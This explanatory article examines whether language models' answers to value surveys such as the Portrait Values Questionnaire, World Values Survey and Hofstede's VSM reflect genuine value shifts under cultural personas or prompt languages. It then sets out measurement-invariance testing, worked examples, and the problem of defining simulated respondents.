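# Testing whether a language model's values mean the same thing when the culture cue changes

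## What can change when a model is told to answer as someone from another culture

Social scientists use value surveys to compare how important things like religion, obedience and leisure are to people in different societies. Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many add a culture cue, either by assigning the model a cultural identity ("You are from Japan") or by switching the prompt to another language, and then treat changed answers as changed values. Survey researchers have long been wary of making the same inference about human groups, because two groups' scores are comparable only if the questions measure the same thing in the same way in both. They call this condition measurement invariance.

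The effect of a persona's nationality on a model's answer can depend on the language of the prompt. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) tested JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV returns a probability for each answer option instead of writing text, and the researchers used these probabilities to compute an expected answer. They described the respondent as Saudi or American, in 12 pairs that differed only in nationality, and asked one question about whether employees should follow an organisation's rules even when they think breaking them would be better for the organisation. The scale ran from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). In English, the Saudi personas scored 0.54 points lower than the American ones, meaning they agreed more. In Arabic, the gap was 0.06.

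The half-point difference in English could be a value shift. Under the Saudi cue, the model would then be expressing more of the value behind the question. In this questionnaire, that value is uncertainty avoidance, roughly a society's unease with ambiguity. The term "value shift" covers any value the model expresses under the cue, whether or not it is the model's default.

It could also be item bias, or differential item functioning, which is a difference on one question that remains when the underlying value is equal. For example, "organisation" might suggest a government ministry under one cue and a start-up under the other. Translation can easily produce item bias. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study of ten models in eleven languages, gives an example from the official versions of a question on whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The German version refers to frequently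 changing partners and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage, so a German and an Egyptian with identical views could answer differently.

The half point could also be a prompt artifact, a change caused by wording, format, option order or random sampling rather than the cue's cultural content. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) kept the respondent a generic human and changed only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative. On a standard map of world cultures, answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, moved 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries, while answers from Qwen2.5-3B, another small open model, moved 0.1.

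For JEV, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, because Asseri and Asseri sent every prompt 30 times and got nearly identical answers. They also tried eight versions of the request, and the overall Saudi–American difference kept its direction in all of them. Item bias is harder to rule out, because the gap on the rules question nearly disappeared in Arabic even though the nationalities were the same in both languages. In a further run, they varied the language of the persona description and the language of the questions separately. Across the whole questionnaire, Arabic questions lowered the share of the published Saudi–US difference that JEV reproduced by 29.5 percentage points, while an Arabic persona description lowered it by 3.9 points, with an interval that included zero. Because they had only one translation, they could not separate the effect of Arabic from the effect of the translator's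 choices. More than one explanation could also be true, since part of the half-point difference may be a value shift and the rest something else.

### Latent values and value items

Researchers can't observe a value directly, so they treat it as a latent value, which they infer from answers to several questions or statements called value items. Items differ in how strongly the answers depend on the value (the loading) and in the answer expected when the value is at its zero point (the intercept). Answers also reflect something specific to each item, such as a job it mentions, a taboo it touches on or an awkward word.

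This is why surveys use several items for each value. Averaging reduces the effect of any one item's quirks, and comparing items can reveal one that behaves differently from the rest. Suppose three items measure obedience and a culture cue raises their average by half a point. If each item rose by half a point, it is reasonable to infer a shift in obedience. If one item rose by a point and a half and the others didn't change, the average is the same, but the increase is probably due to something specific to that item.

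JEV's uncertainty avoidance score looks more like the second case. The index combines four items: how often the respondent feels nervous, the respondent's health, whether a good manager can lack precise answers, and the rules question. In English, the Saudi personas scored 15.5 points higher than the American ones. Applying the index formula to Asseri and Asseri's item results shows that the manager and rules items add about 21 points to this gap, while nervousness and health subtract about 6. The Saudi personas were, if anything, slightly less nervous. So the index rose without the general movement across items expected from a shift in one underlying value, although four loosely related items are weak evidence either way.

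Answers to several items can move together without a shift in values. A response bias, meaning a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one option whatever the item says, can push them all in the same direction. A general tendency to agree does not explain JEV's answers here, since the Saudi personas agreed more with the statement on rules and less with the one on managers.

### The questionnaires

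Most of the evidence on models comes from three families of instruments. One is based on the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz built on his theory of basic human values. Respondents read short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who finds it important to look after those close to them, which respondents rate from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Researchers infer respondents' values from the people they see as similar, according to documentation from the German social science institute GESIS. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*, Schwartz describes several versions, including a 21-item one for the European Social Survey and a later revision. The revised version has 57 items, three for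 each of 19 values. Schwartz's theory arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours such as independence and novelty tend to go together and values on opposite sides conflict. Researchers usually subtract each respondent's average across all items from their scores, so that the scores reflect priorities rather than a habit of giving high ratings.

The World Values Survey (WVS) is a much broader questionnaire that researchers run in waves in countries around the world, most recently from 2017 to 2022. Its best-known product is the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places societies on two dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values (World Values Survey, *WVS Cultural Map*, 2023). Studies of language models usually compute a model's position on the map from ten indicators, including happiness, trust in people, the importance of God,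 national pride and the justifiability of abortion. The survey's fame is a drawback for testing models. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) warn in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* that current models have very probably memorised its questions and results. A model could then reproduce a country's published answers without having any general picture of what people there value.

The rules question comes from Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module (VSM). Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) contains 24 content items on five-point scales, with four items used to score each of six dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Each formula also includes a constant that the researcher chooses. Nobody has published the constants behind the official country scores, so the distance between a model's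 score and a country's score has no fixed meaning. Under the VSM's conditions of use, researchers should use it only to compare samples from two or more societies that match in everything but culture, and never to score an individual or a single group. Quoting one model's "individualism score" on its own breaks those conditions, though comparing matched Saudi and American personas at least follows their form. Several items also assume life experience that a model does not have. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the question about pride in one's citizenship drew the fewest usable answers.

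### How researchers give a culture cue

The simplest cue names a nationality, but researchers word it in ways that set different tasks. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared three wordings on 101 World Values Survey questions. "I am from Egypt" describes the user and leaves open whether the model should adapt, "Answer as if you are from Egypt" assigns a role, and "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" requests a forecast. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's answers moved 0.17 away from its English answers without a cue when the user's country was given, 0.19 when it was assigned a role, and 0.26 when it was asked for a forecast. They moved only 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 closer to the answers of real respondents. Qwen3-235B's answers moved further from those of real British, Canadian and American respondents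 when it was asked to forecast them. A large change in a model's answers is therefore poor evidence that the new answers are accurate.

Other researchers write a detailed persona with an age, an occupation or a whole biography. Detail does not always strengthen the cultural signal. In Asseri and Asseri's English runs, personas with only a country reproduced 96% of the published Saudi–US difference along its direction, compared with 85% for personas that also included gender and age. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, argue that demographic traits are only indirect proxies for the values that shape answers, and build personas from people's survey responses instead. The prompts in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) also give a profile of the person's background, attitudes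 and values before the survey questions. Such profiles may well improve a simulation, but some of the answers may just repeat the profile, which makes them weak evidence of how a nationality alone affects the model's answers.

The language of the prompt can serve as a cultural cue even when the prompt states no identity. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, changing the language altered answers about as much as naming a culture did, but naming a culture brought them closer to the answers of people from the corresponding country. Language is also the hardest cue to isolate, because changing it means translating every item, which can introduce item bias.

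Testing any culture cue requires a baseline prompt that tells the model to answer as a person. When GPT-4 was asked without a persona how important leisure time is in its life, it sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes chose "not at all important" on the grounds that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure. Telling it to answer as a Japanese person would remove the second kind of answer, but so would telling it to answer as a person. A researcher who compared the Japanese cue with no cue would therefore count the effect of "person" as an effect of "Japanese".

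### What "the model's values changed" can mean

Even when a culture cue genuinely changes the values in a model's answers, the new values may belong to the persona rather than the model. The cue does not alter the trained network, and the usual answers return without it, so the change is weak evidence of a shift in the model's default dispositions, meaning what it favours when nobody has assigned it a role. A model can also play a role and still identify itself as a model. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, playing an engineer, replied when asked that it was a large language model but also an engineer. Defaults can persist during role-play, too. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of models playing fictional characters, found that for three-quarters of choices, the model's default action was already one the character would accept. The persona may therefore have little influence on an answer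 that suits it.

A weaker claim is that the model now portrays a population accurately, which can only be tested against people's answers. JEV's Saudi personas differed from its American ones in roughly the same direction as the published scores. But on long-term orientation, the Saudi personas scored 33 points lower than the American ones, while Hofstede's Saudi score is 10 points higher than his American score. The published scores come from unmatched samples and different periods, so this comparison is only a rough check.

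The model may instead portray a stereotype. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that Gemini, answering as a Dutch respondent, described a dream job leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields, and that Llama, answering as a Russian, opened its answers with "Comrade". Stereotypes are harder to spot in numerical scores because they often get the direction of a cultural difference right but exaggerate its size. JEV's Saudi personas scored 43 points lower on indulgence than its American ones, compared with a gap of 16 points in Hofstede's scores. Exaggeration is only one sign of stereotyping, and a reference score can be wrong. Better human data would help. The dataset in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) records each participant's own answer to Schwartz and Hofstede items, along with the answer they think most people in their culture would give. Researchers can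 use it to check whether a model's answers resemble people's own answers or their beliefs about others in their culture.

A questionnaire can assess accuracy and stereotyping if comparable human answers exist and the items work the same way under each cue. It can assess default dispositions only through the model's answers about itself, and only when researchers give no cue. Wightman and colleagues questioned ten recent models without a cue and found refusal rates from under 1% to about 21%, so even these answers are incomplete. Other kinds of test are needed to show whether a model's behavior matches its answers.

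These distinctions matter when evaluating alignment, meaning how far a model's conduct fits the values of the people it affects, because each diagnosis calls for a different response. A developer who mistakes a faulty translation for a missing value may retrain the model when only the question needed fixing. One who mistakes a prompt artifact for cultural sensitivity will see the effect disappear when a customer words the request differently. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that cultural alignment was not stable across evaluation designs, that alignment on some issues did not predict alignment on others, and that prompts could not reliably steer a model to a culture's perspective. A good portrayal on request is also weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, where most people never state their nationality. When Asseri and Asseri put the questions to JEV in Arabic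 without describing a respondent, its answers were still closer to those of its American personas than to those of its Saudi personas in seven of the eight request designs.

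## What configural, metric and scalar invariance test

When JEV answered as a Saudi, its uncertainty avoidance index went up even though the four items behind the index moved in different directions. To tell whether a pattern like this is a value shift, a researcher needs to know how far each item should move when the value changes. Survey researchers specify this with a measurement model, an equation that links each answer to the latent value. They then test whether the same equation holds in every group.

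### The measurement model

For items that measure one latent value, the equation is:

answer = intercept + loading × latent value + error

In symbols, this is y = ν + λη + ε. The intercept ν and the loading λ belong to the item, and the latent value η belongs to the respondent. Suppose an item about obedience has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8. The model predicts an answer of 3 from someone whose latent value is zero and 3.8 from someone one unit higher. The error term ε covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a lapse of attention or a memory the question triggers.

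A latent value has no natural unit or zero point, so researchers choose both. They often fix one item's loading at 1, which expresses the latent value in points on that item's answer scale, and set the latent average to zero in one group. If a second group's latent average is 0.5, it is half a point higher than the first group's.

Averaging the equation over a group gives its mean answer, which is the intercept plus the loading times the group's latent average. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, a review by Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), writes this equation with separate parameters for each group. Two groups' mean answers can differ because the item has a different loading or intercept in each group, or because their latent averages differ, and only the latter is a difference in values.

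Researchers estimate the loadings from how answers vary together. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance of two items is the product of their loadings and the variance of the latent value. Researchers therefore need respondents within each group who differ from one another.

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the standard general definition of invariance, which he credited to Mellenbergh:

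F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x stands for the answers, w for the latent value, v for whatever defines the groups, such as nationality, and F for the probability distribution. Among people with the same latent value, each answer must be equally likely in every group. For example, an Egyptian and a German who value obedience equally must be equally likely to choose "strongly agree". Invariance requires scores to be comparable but doesn't require them to be equal, so Egyptians and Germans may still differ in how much they value obedience.

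Meredith also argued that item bias probably comes from latent variables that the test's designers did not intend to measure. The question on casual sex fits this account, because its Arabic wording also brings in attitudes to marriage.

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply the same equation and definition to language models, with humans and models as the groups. They argue that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models. In a study of culture cues, each group is the set of answers a model gives under one cue, so v is the cue.

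### Three nested models

Researchers can't observe latent values, so they can't check Meredith's definition directly. Instead, they fit a series of models to the answers, each adding constraints to the previous one. If the fit gets much worse when they require some parameters to be equal across groups, they conclude that those parameters differ.

The first model tests configural invariance. It assigns the same items to the same latent values in every group, but lets each group have its own loadings and intercepts. It fails if, for example, a question about obeying parents correlates with the other obedience items in one country but with the religion items in another. "Obedience" would then be a different mixture of attitudes in each country. If the test passes, researchers can say that the items have the same structure in every group. Leitgöb and colleagues say this does not allow them to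 compare scores, and suggest also checking that each standardised loading is at least 0.3 to 0.4.

The later tests measure how much worse the fit becomes relative to this first, configural model. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers often fail to test the configural model properly. If that model is wrong, a small further loss of fit is weak evidence that the groups are comparable.

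Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. A one-unit increase in the latent value must raise the expected answer to an item by the same amount in every group. It fails when an item depends strongly on the value in one group and weakly in another. For example, attending religious services might indicate faith well where attendance is a personal choice but poorly where almost everybody goes. If metric invariance holds, researchers can compare how the value relates to other variables, such as whether ten extra years of age go with the same increase in religiosity in two countries. Leitgöb and colleagues limit these comparisons to unstandardised associations, meaning covariances and regression coefficients in the original units. Ordinary correlations also depend on how much people within each group differ.

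Comparing group averages requires scalar invariance, which adds the condition that each item's intercept is equal across groups. People with the same latent value must then have the same expected answer to each item, whichever group they belong to. Scalar invariance fails when one group answers an item higher or lower than its latent average predicts.

Meredith found such a failure in data from 86 women and 71 men who had taken 12 cognitive tests. A model with three latent abilities fitted acceptably when he allowed women and men to differ on particular tests beyond what the three abilities predicted (p = 0.18). When he required every sex difference in average scores to come from the three abilities, the model no longer fitted (p = 0.002). Mental arithmetic and card rotation were among the tests with sex differences that the abilities did not explain.

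A recent questionnaire translation passed all three tests. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people, some in English and some in Chinese, to rate how empathic a technology seemed on ten items. Both groups gave similar ratings to systems that behaved empathically, but Chinese participants gave substantially higher ratings to systems that did not. Scalar invariance makes it less likely that one badly translated item caused this gap. But all ten items are worded positively, so a reluctance among Chinese participants to use the bottom of the scale could also have caused it.

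Meredith's definition is stronger than scalar invariance because it covers the whole distribution of answers, not just expected answers. Researchers can also require equal error variances, a condition called strict invariance, though most applied studies do not test it.

### Estimation and cutoffs

Researchers usually test invariance with multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. "Confirmatory" means that the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which latent value. Software then estimates the parameters for all groups at once, so that the model reproduces the observed averages, variances and covariances as closely as possible.

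The basic equation treats answers as continuous, but most value items offer only a few ordered options. Sokolov (2019), in *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to Lack of Measurement Invariance*, describes the usual solution, which assumes that each item has a continuous underlying response divided by thresholds into the available options. A five-point item has four thresholds. Two people who agree equally strongly can choose different options if the threshold between "agree" and "strongly agree" is higher for one of them. For ordered answers, scalar invariance therefore requires equal thresholds instead of equal intercepts.

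Researchers originally compared the models with a chi-square test, which checks whether the added constraints worsen the fit more than chance would. In large samples, this test rejects invariance over trivial differences. Sokolov cites simulations by Rutkowski and Svetina with 10 to 20 groups, in which the test sometimes rejected invariance for data generated to be fully invariant.

Most researchers now rely on fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model fits than a baseline model in which the items are unrelated:

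CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

Here χ² measures the model's misfit, and df is its degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are the number of observed averages, variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. The subscript 0 marks the baseline model. A CFI of 1 is a perfect fit, and researchers usually look for at least 0.90 or 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size. It is zero for a perfect fit, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 or 0.08.

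The most common cutoffs for the change in fit between models come from the simulations in Chen's *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (2007). For groups of more than 300 people, a fall in CFI of more than 0.01 together with a rise in RMSEA of more than 0.015 indicates non-invariance. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study using the European Social Survey, describes the standardised root mean square residual as an alternative to RMSEA. Chen's simulations covered only two groups. The changes in fit also depended on the pattern of non-invariance, so the same fall in CFI can reflect different amounts of bias in different questionnaires.

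Other simulations led to different cutoffs. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, recommended a much stricter CFI cutoff of 0.002. In 2014, Rutkowski and Svetina proposed looser limits for loadings across 10 or 20 groups, allowing CFI to fall by 0.02 and RMSEA to rise by 0.03. In 2017, they proposed limits of 0.004 for CFI and 0.05 for RMSEA, using an estimation method designed for ordered answers. Sokolov then simulated 10 to 50 groups under 81 conditions. CFI generally separated fully invariant data from strongly non-invariant data but sometimes missed small violations, and RMSEA performed worse. He suggested his own cutoffs but advised readers to use them "with great caution".

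Different indices can also support different conclusions about the same data. In *Creativity as a Means to Well-Being in Times of COVID-19 Pandemic*, a three-country study, CFI was 0.928 for the configural model, 0.922 for the metric model and 0.881 for the scalar model. By the 0.01 criterion, equal loadings passed and equal intercepts failed. But RMSEA rose by only 0.010 at the scalar step, so a rule that rejects invariance only when both indices worsen beyond their cutoffs would have accepted scalar invariance. One reason RMSEA rose so little is that it divides the misfit by the degrees of freedom, and this model had nearly 2,000. A simple chi-square difference test would have rejected even equal loadings, because the difference was 181 and the threshold for significance at the 5% level was about 81.

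This leaves researchers a lot of room to choose a favourable test. In *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, Putnick and Bornstein (2016) reviewed published psychological research and found that studies reporting fit indices tended to reach higher levels of invariance. A claim that a questionnaire "passed" is hard to interpret without the size of each change in fit and the cutoff the researchers used.

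### A worked example

In an invented example, four items measure obedience, with loadings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. A researcher collects answers from a model under two culture cues, and the second cue raises the latent value by 0.5. If the loadings and intercepts stay the same, each item should rise by its loading times 0.5, which gives rises of 0.50, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.35. The mean score then rises by 0.425.

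Suppose the fourth item also has an intercept 0.6 higher under the second cue, perhaps because it mentions a school uniform and the cue suggests a country where every pupil wears one. The item then rises by 0.95 instead of 0.35, and the mean rises by 0.575. A researcher who looks only at the mean would overestimate the effect of the cue by about a third.

The metric test does not detect this. Adding 0.6 to every answer on one item leaves its covariances with the other items unchanged, so equal loadings still fit. The scalar model cannot match all four rises exactly, because it allows only one latent shift to explain them. If the items have equal error variances, the best-fitting shift is about 0.64.

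| Item | Loading | Rise from the value shift alone | Rise with the biased fourth item | Rise in the scalar model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.45 | +0.50 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.546 | +0.03 |

The compromise predicts the mean fairly well but the individual items badly, and the fourth item has by far the largest gap. To find such an item, researchers often use modification indices, which estimate how much the fit would improve if they dropped a single equality constraint. *Measurement Invariance* (Cheung, 2025) lists this method alongside alignment and direct comparison of items. Here, dropping the constraint on the fourth item's intercept removes all the misfit. The other three items are all consistent with a latent shift of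 0.5, and the remaining 0.6 on the fourth item is the difference in its intercept.

Whether this fails the test depends on the cutoff. If the latent value has a variance of 1 and each item has an error variance of 0.5, the intercept difference lowers CFI by about 0.09, far beyond the 0.01 limit. But the fall in CFI is roughly proportional to the square of the difference, so a difference of 0.2 would lower CFI by only about 0.01 and might pass. That difference would still add 0.05 to the mean score, even if the latent value had not changed.

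So a pass does not guarantee an unbiased comparison. *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest* warns that measurement differences can substantially bias a comparison even when the invariant model fits closely, and that a test can also fail because of differences too small to matter. For a culture cue, it therefore helps to check both whether the model passes and how much the estimated latent shift changes when the doubtful constraint is dropped.

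A changed loading has a different effect. Suppose all four intercepts are equal, but the third item's loading is 0.9 under the first cue and 0.3 under the second. With the same latent shift of 0.5, this item rises by 0.15 instead of 0.45. The mean of the four items rises by 0.35 instead of 0.425, so the researcher would now underestimate the shift.

This time, the metric test can detect the problem. If the latent variance is 1 under both cues, the third item's covariances with items 1, 2 and 4 fall from 0.90, 0.72 and 0.63 to 0.30, 0.24 and 0.21, while the covariances among the other three items stay the same. A change in the latent variance could not explain this, because it would change all the covariances in the same proportion.

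The bias also depends on the respondent's latent value, so no constant correction can remove it. At a latent value of zero, the third item has the same expected answer under both cues. At +1, the expected answer is 0.6 lower under the second cue, and at −1 it is 0.6 higher. Researchers test loadings before intercepts because, if the loadings differ, equal intercepts only show that expected answers match at the zero point the researcher chose.

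### When full invariance fails

Full invariance is rare in cross-national surveys, so researchers have developed several ways to compare groups without it. One is partial invariance, in which they keep a biased item in the model but let its loading or intercept differ between groups. In the invented example, letting the fourth item's intercept differ recovers the correct latent shift of 0.5. The raw average of the four answers still rises by 0.575, so the researcher has to report the latent estimate to benefit from the correction.

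Partial invariance assumes that the items still held equal are unbiased. Byrne and colleagues (1989) and Steenkamp and Baumgartner (1998) suggested that two such items per latent value may be enough. Leitgöb and colleagues cite two later simulation studies that found partial invariance insufficient and a more detailed one from 2019 that found it sufficient under various conditions. Cross-cultural researchers have long used the approach. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, used full or partial invariance as the basis for a common scale when they compared mood ratings from Minnesota and China. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance reported for about a third of the tests they reviewed.

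Another option, approximate invariance, replaces exact equality with near equality. In the Bayesian version, the researcher sets a prior distribution for the differences between groups, centred on zero with a small variance. Leitgöb and colleagues give a variance of 0.01 as an example. The standard deviation is then 0.1, so about 95% of differences should fall within 0.2 of zero. Researchers may try several variances and keep the smallest that still gives a good fit, although Leitgöb and colleagues prefer choosing the variance before running the model.

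This approach works best when many small differences cancel out across items and groups. It is poorly suited to one large bias like the 0.6 intercept difference, which lies six standard deviations from zero under that distribution. The method would pull the biased item's estimate towards the average and distort the estimates for the unbiased items. A mistranslated question or a taboo in one country could easily produce such a bias.

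The alignment method, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, starts from the configural model, where every group has its own loadings and intercepts. Researchers can assign the groups any latent averages and variances without changing how well that model fits, because the loadings and intercepts can adjust to compensate. Alignment chooses the averages and variances that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across groups, using a penalty that favours a few large differences over many small ones.

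In the example with the biased fourth item, a latent shift of 0.5 leaves a single intercept difference of 0.6. A shift of 0.64 leaves the differences shown in the table on all four items. A shift of 1.36 removes the difference on the fourth item but leaves differences of 0.86, 0.69 and 0.77 on the others. The usual penalty is roughly the square root of each difference, which gives totals of 0.77, 1.78 and 2.63 for the three shifts. Alignment selects the shift with the lowest total, 0.5, so the researcher does not have to identify the biased item first.

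Alignment succeeds here because the true explanation is also the simplest one. If most items were biased in a consistent way, it would treat the biased majority as normal and assign the difference to the unbiased minority. Leitgöb and colleagues report a rule of thumb that the method should work if fewer than 20% of the parameters differ, though it has also worked in simulations where half of them did. They stress that the percentage matters less than whether a simpler but false explanation fits the data.

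Alignment does not always give usable results. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed responses to a 12-item questionnaire on trust in scientists from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. Loadings were comparable, but intercepts were not, and a partial-invariance model failed to converge. Alignment gave acceptable results for only two of the four latent variables, benevolence and openness.

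When Yang and Ma ranked countries on those two aligned scores, 62 of the 68 had a different rank from the original study, by a median of three places. Most of this change seems to come from dropping the other two variables. Ranking on the unaligned scores for benevolence and openness also changed the ranks of 62 countries, and aligning them changed 36 ranks by a median of one place. The overall order changed little in any of these comparisons. In this case, non-invariance was a bigger problem for claims about exact ranks than for broad comparisons between countries.

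### Why some items have to serve as anchors

All these methods compare items with one another. In the invented example, the researcher observes four changes in average answers and uses them to estimate one latent shift, which leaves three independent checks. These checks can show that the fourth item doesn't match the other three, but they can't show whether the problem is in the fourth item or in the others.

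Suppose the researcher trusted the fourth item and doubted the other three. They would divide its rise of 0.95 by its loading of 0.7, get a latent shift of 1.36, and conclude that the other three items are biased downwards. This explanation fits the data exactly as well as a shift of 0.5 with one item biased upwards. The second explanation is more plausible if biased items are rare, but their rarity is an assumption. The items a researcher relies on to fix the comparison are called anchors.

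The problem is worse when the items split evenly. In JEV's uncertainty avoidance index, two items pushed the Saudi score up and two pushed it down, so there is no majority to treat as unbiased. When an index has only two items and they disagree, a researcher has no statistical way to tell which one is biased.

The scalar model can fit perfectly even when the second cue changes only the intercepts. For example, changing the four intercepts by 0.50, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.35 would produce the same item averages as a shift of 0.5 in the latent value. A general habit of agreeing would produce nearly the same pattern if the items had similar loadings, so researchers also use items worded in the opposite direction.

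Evidence for an anchor must therefore come from outside the test. For human surveys, Leitgöb and colleagues recommend careful translation, pretesting and web probing, in which respondents explain in their own words how they understood a question. For a prompted model, a good anchor would be an item whose answer the culture cue can affect only through the value, and not through a local custom, an institution or a loaded translation.

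## Who counts as a respondent when one model answers for every culture

Invariance tests require respondents who differ from one another within each group. A single model answering as "a person from Egypt" does not supply such a group, so researchers have to build one from simulated respondents. Each simulated respondent is a set of model answers that researchers treat as one person's answers.

The obvious candidates for a respondent are repeated samples from one prompt, paraphrases of the prompt, different personas under one culture cue, and different models. Sühr and colleagues list this choice as an open problem in evaluating models, since some researchers treat a model as an individual and others treat it as a population. The choice determines what a correlation between two obedience items means, and sometimes whether a correlation is possible.

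### Repeated samples of one prompt

Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer as a person from Egypt, asks four obedience items, each in a fresh conversation, and repeats this 1,000 times. The resulting table has 1,000 rows and looks like survey data, but only the row number links the four answers in each row. The researcher could shuffle any column and the table would be just as good a record of how the model answers.

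In symbols, the probability of a pair of answers is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt)

The covariance of the two items is therefore zero. In the measurement model, if every pair of items has zero covariance, either the latent value does not vary or at most one item has a nonzero loading. In both cases, there is no common factor to estimate. More samples don't help, because they only bring the observed correlations closer to zero. Chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.10 with 100 repeats and 0.03 with 1,000. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, spreads out the answers to each item but leaves the covariances at zero.

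Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of independence on a different task in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*. They had eight prompted classifiers judge whether each of 20 chatbot responses was unsafe, with each classifier judging each response 100 times. For any one response, the correlations between classifiers lay between −0.10 and 0.15, and only one of the 20 responses showed significant dependence, the number expected by chance. When they pooled all 20, correlations reached 0.69 because the classifiers tended to find the same responses difficult. They compared different classifiers on one question, whereas a survey compares one model's answers to different questions, but in both cases each call uses fresh randomness, so answers correlate only when something in the prompts varies.

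A simulation can match the average answer to every item and still get the correlations between items wrong. For example, suppose two populations answer the same two yes/no items. In the first population, half the people say yes to both items and half say no to both. In the second, half say yes only to the first item and half say yes only to the second. Each item has 50% agreement in both populations, but the correlation between the items is +1 in the first population and −1 in the second.

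Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, measured the loss on the 21 value items of the European Social Survey. They trained two small models to predict people's answers from their backgrounds and compared the simulated and human values of Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently a set of items works together:

α = r / (r − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

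Here r is the number of items. For unrelated items, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, so alpha is zero. When the models predicted each item separately, they matched the share of people choosing each option fairly closely, but alpha was wrong by 0.36 to 0.50 on average. When they also had the respondent's earlier answers, the error fell to between 0.08 and 0.13. These simulated respondents had different backgrounds, which can produce some correlation between items, but with one fixed prompt there would be no correlation.

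Researchers usually ask a model each item separately, according to Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They collected 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions for each of ten demographic groups, then calculated correlations across the ten group averages. The 500 answers made each average precise, but the correlations still rested on ten data points. These correlations describe differences between groups, such as Germans and Americans, so they can't supply the within-group loadings that an invariance test needs. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra, 2026) notes more generally that repeated queries reduce random error in estimates of a model's own distribution of answers, whereas additional human respondents reduce error in estimates of a population.

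### The whole questionnaire in one conversation

If the researcher asks all the items in one conversation, the model generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so the answers can correlate, and it is hard to tell why. An early answer may lead the model to settle on a particular kind of person, whose values then shape the later answers. That would be fairly close to a latent value. But the model may also just repeat itself. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, suggest that a model may choose a scale point early, such as 4 for positive statements, and reuse it on items with similar wording, though their data could not test this hypothesis.

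Splitting a questionnaire across several requests can change a model's scores. In one set of experiments, researchers gave models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and a 68-item questionnaire about work. For five models, they compared asking every item in one request with dividing the items among several. Using three requests changed the scores by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the model. With 12 requests, the average change reached 1.26 standard deviations for Llama 4 Maverick. Repeating the same request in a larger sample gave differences of about 0.09 standard deviations.

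If carry-over makes each answer depend only on the one before it, with a correlation of 0.5, then items two places apart correlate at 0.25 and items three places apart at 0.125. Correlations from a common factor depend on the items' loadings, not their order, so a researcher can expose this kind of carry-over by shuffling the items for each simulated respondent. More persistent carry-over is harder to detect. If the language model stays on whichever side of the scale its first answer fell, all the items correlate about equally and a one-factor model fits well, even though the supposed latent value is one random draw. Items worded in the opposite direction can help, because a consistent person should switch sides on them.

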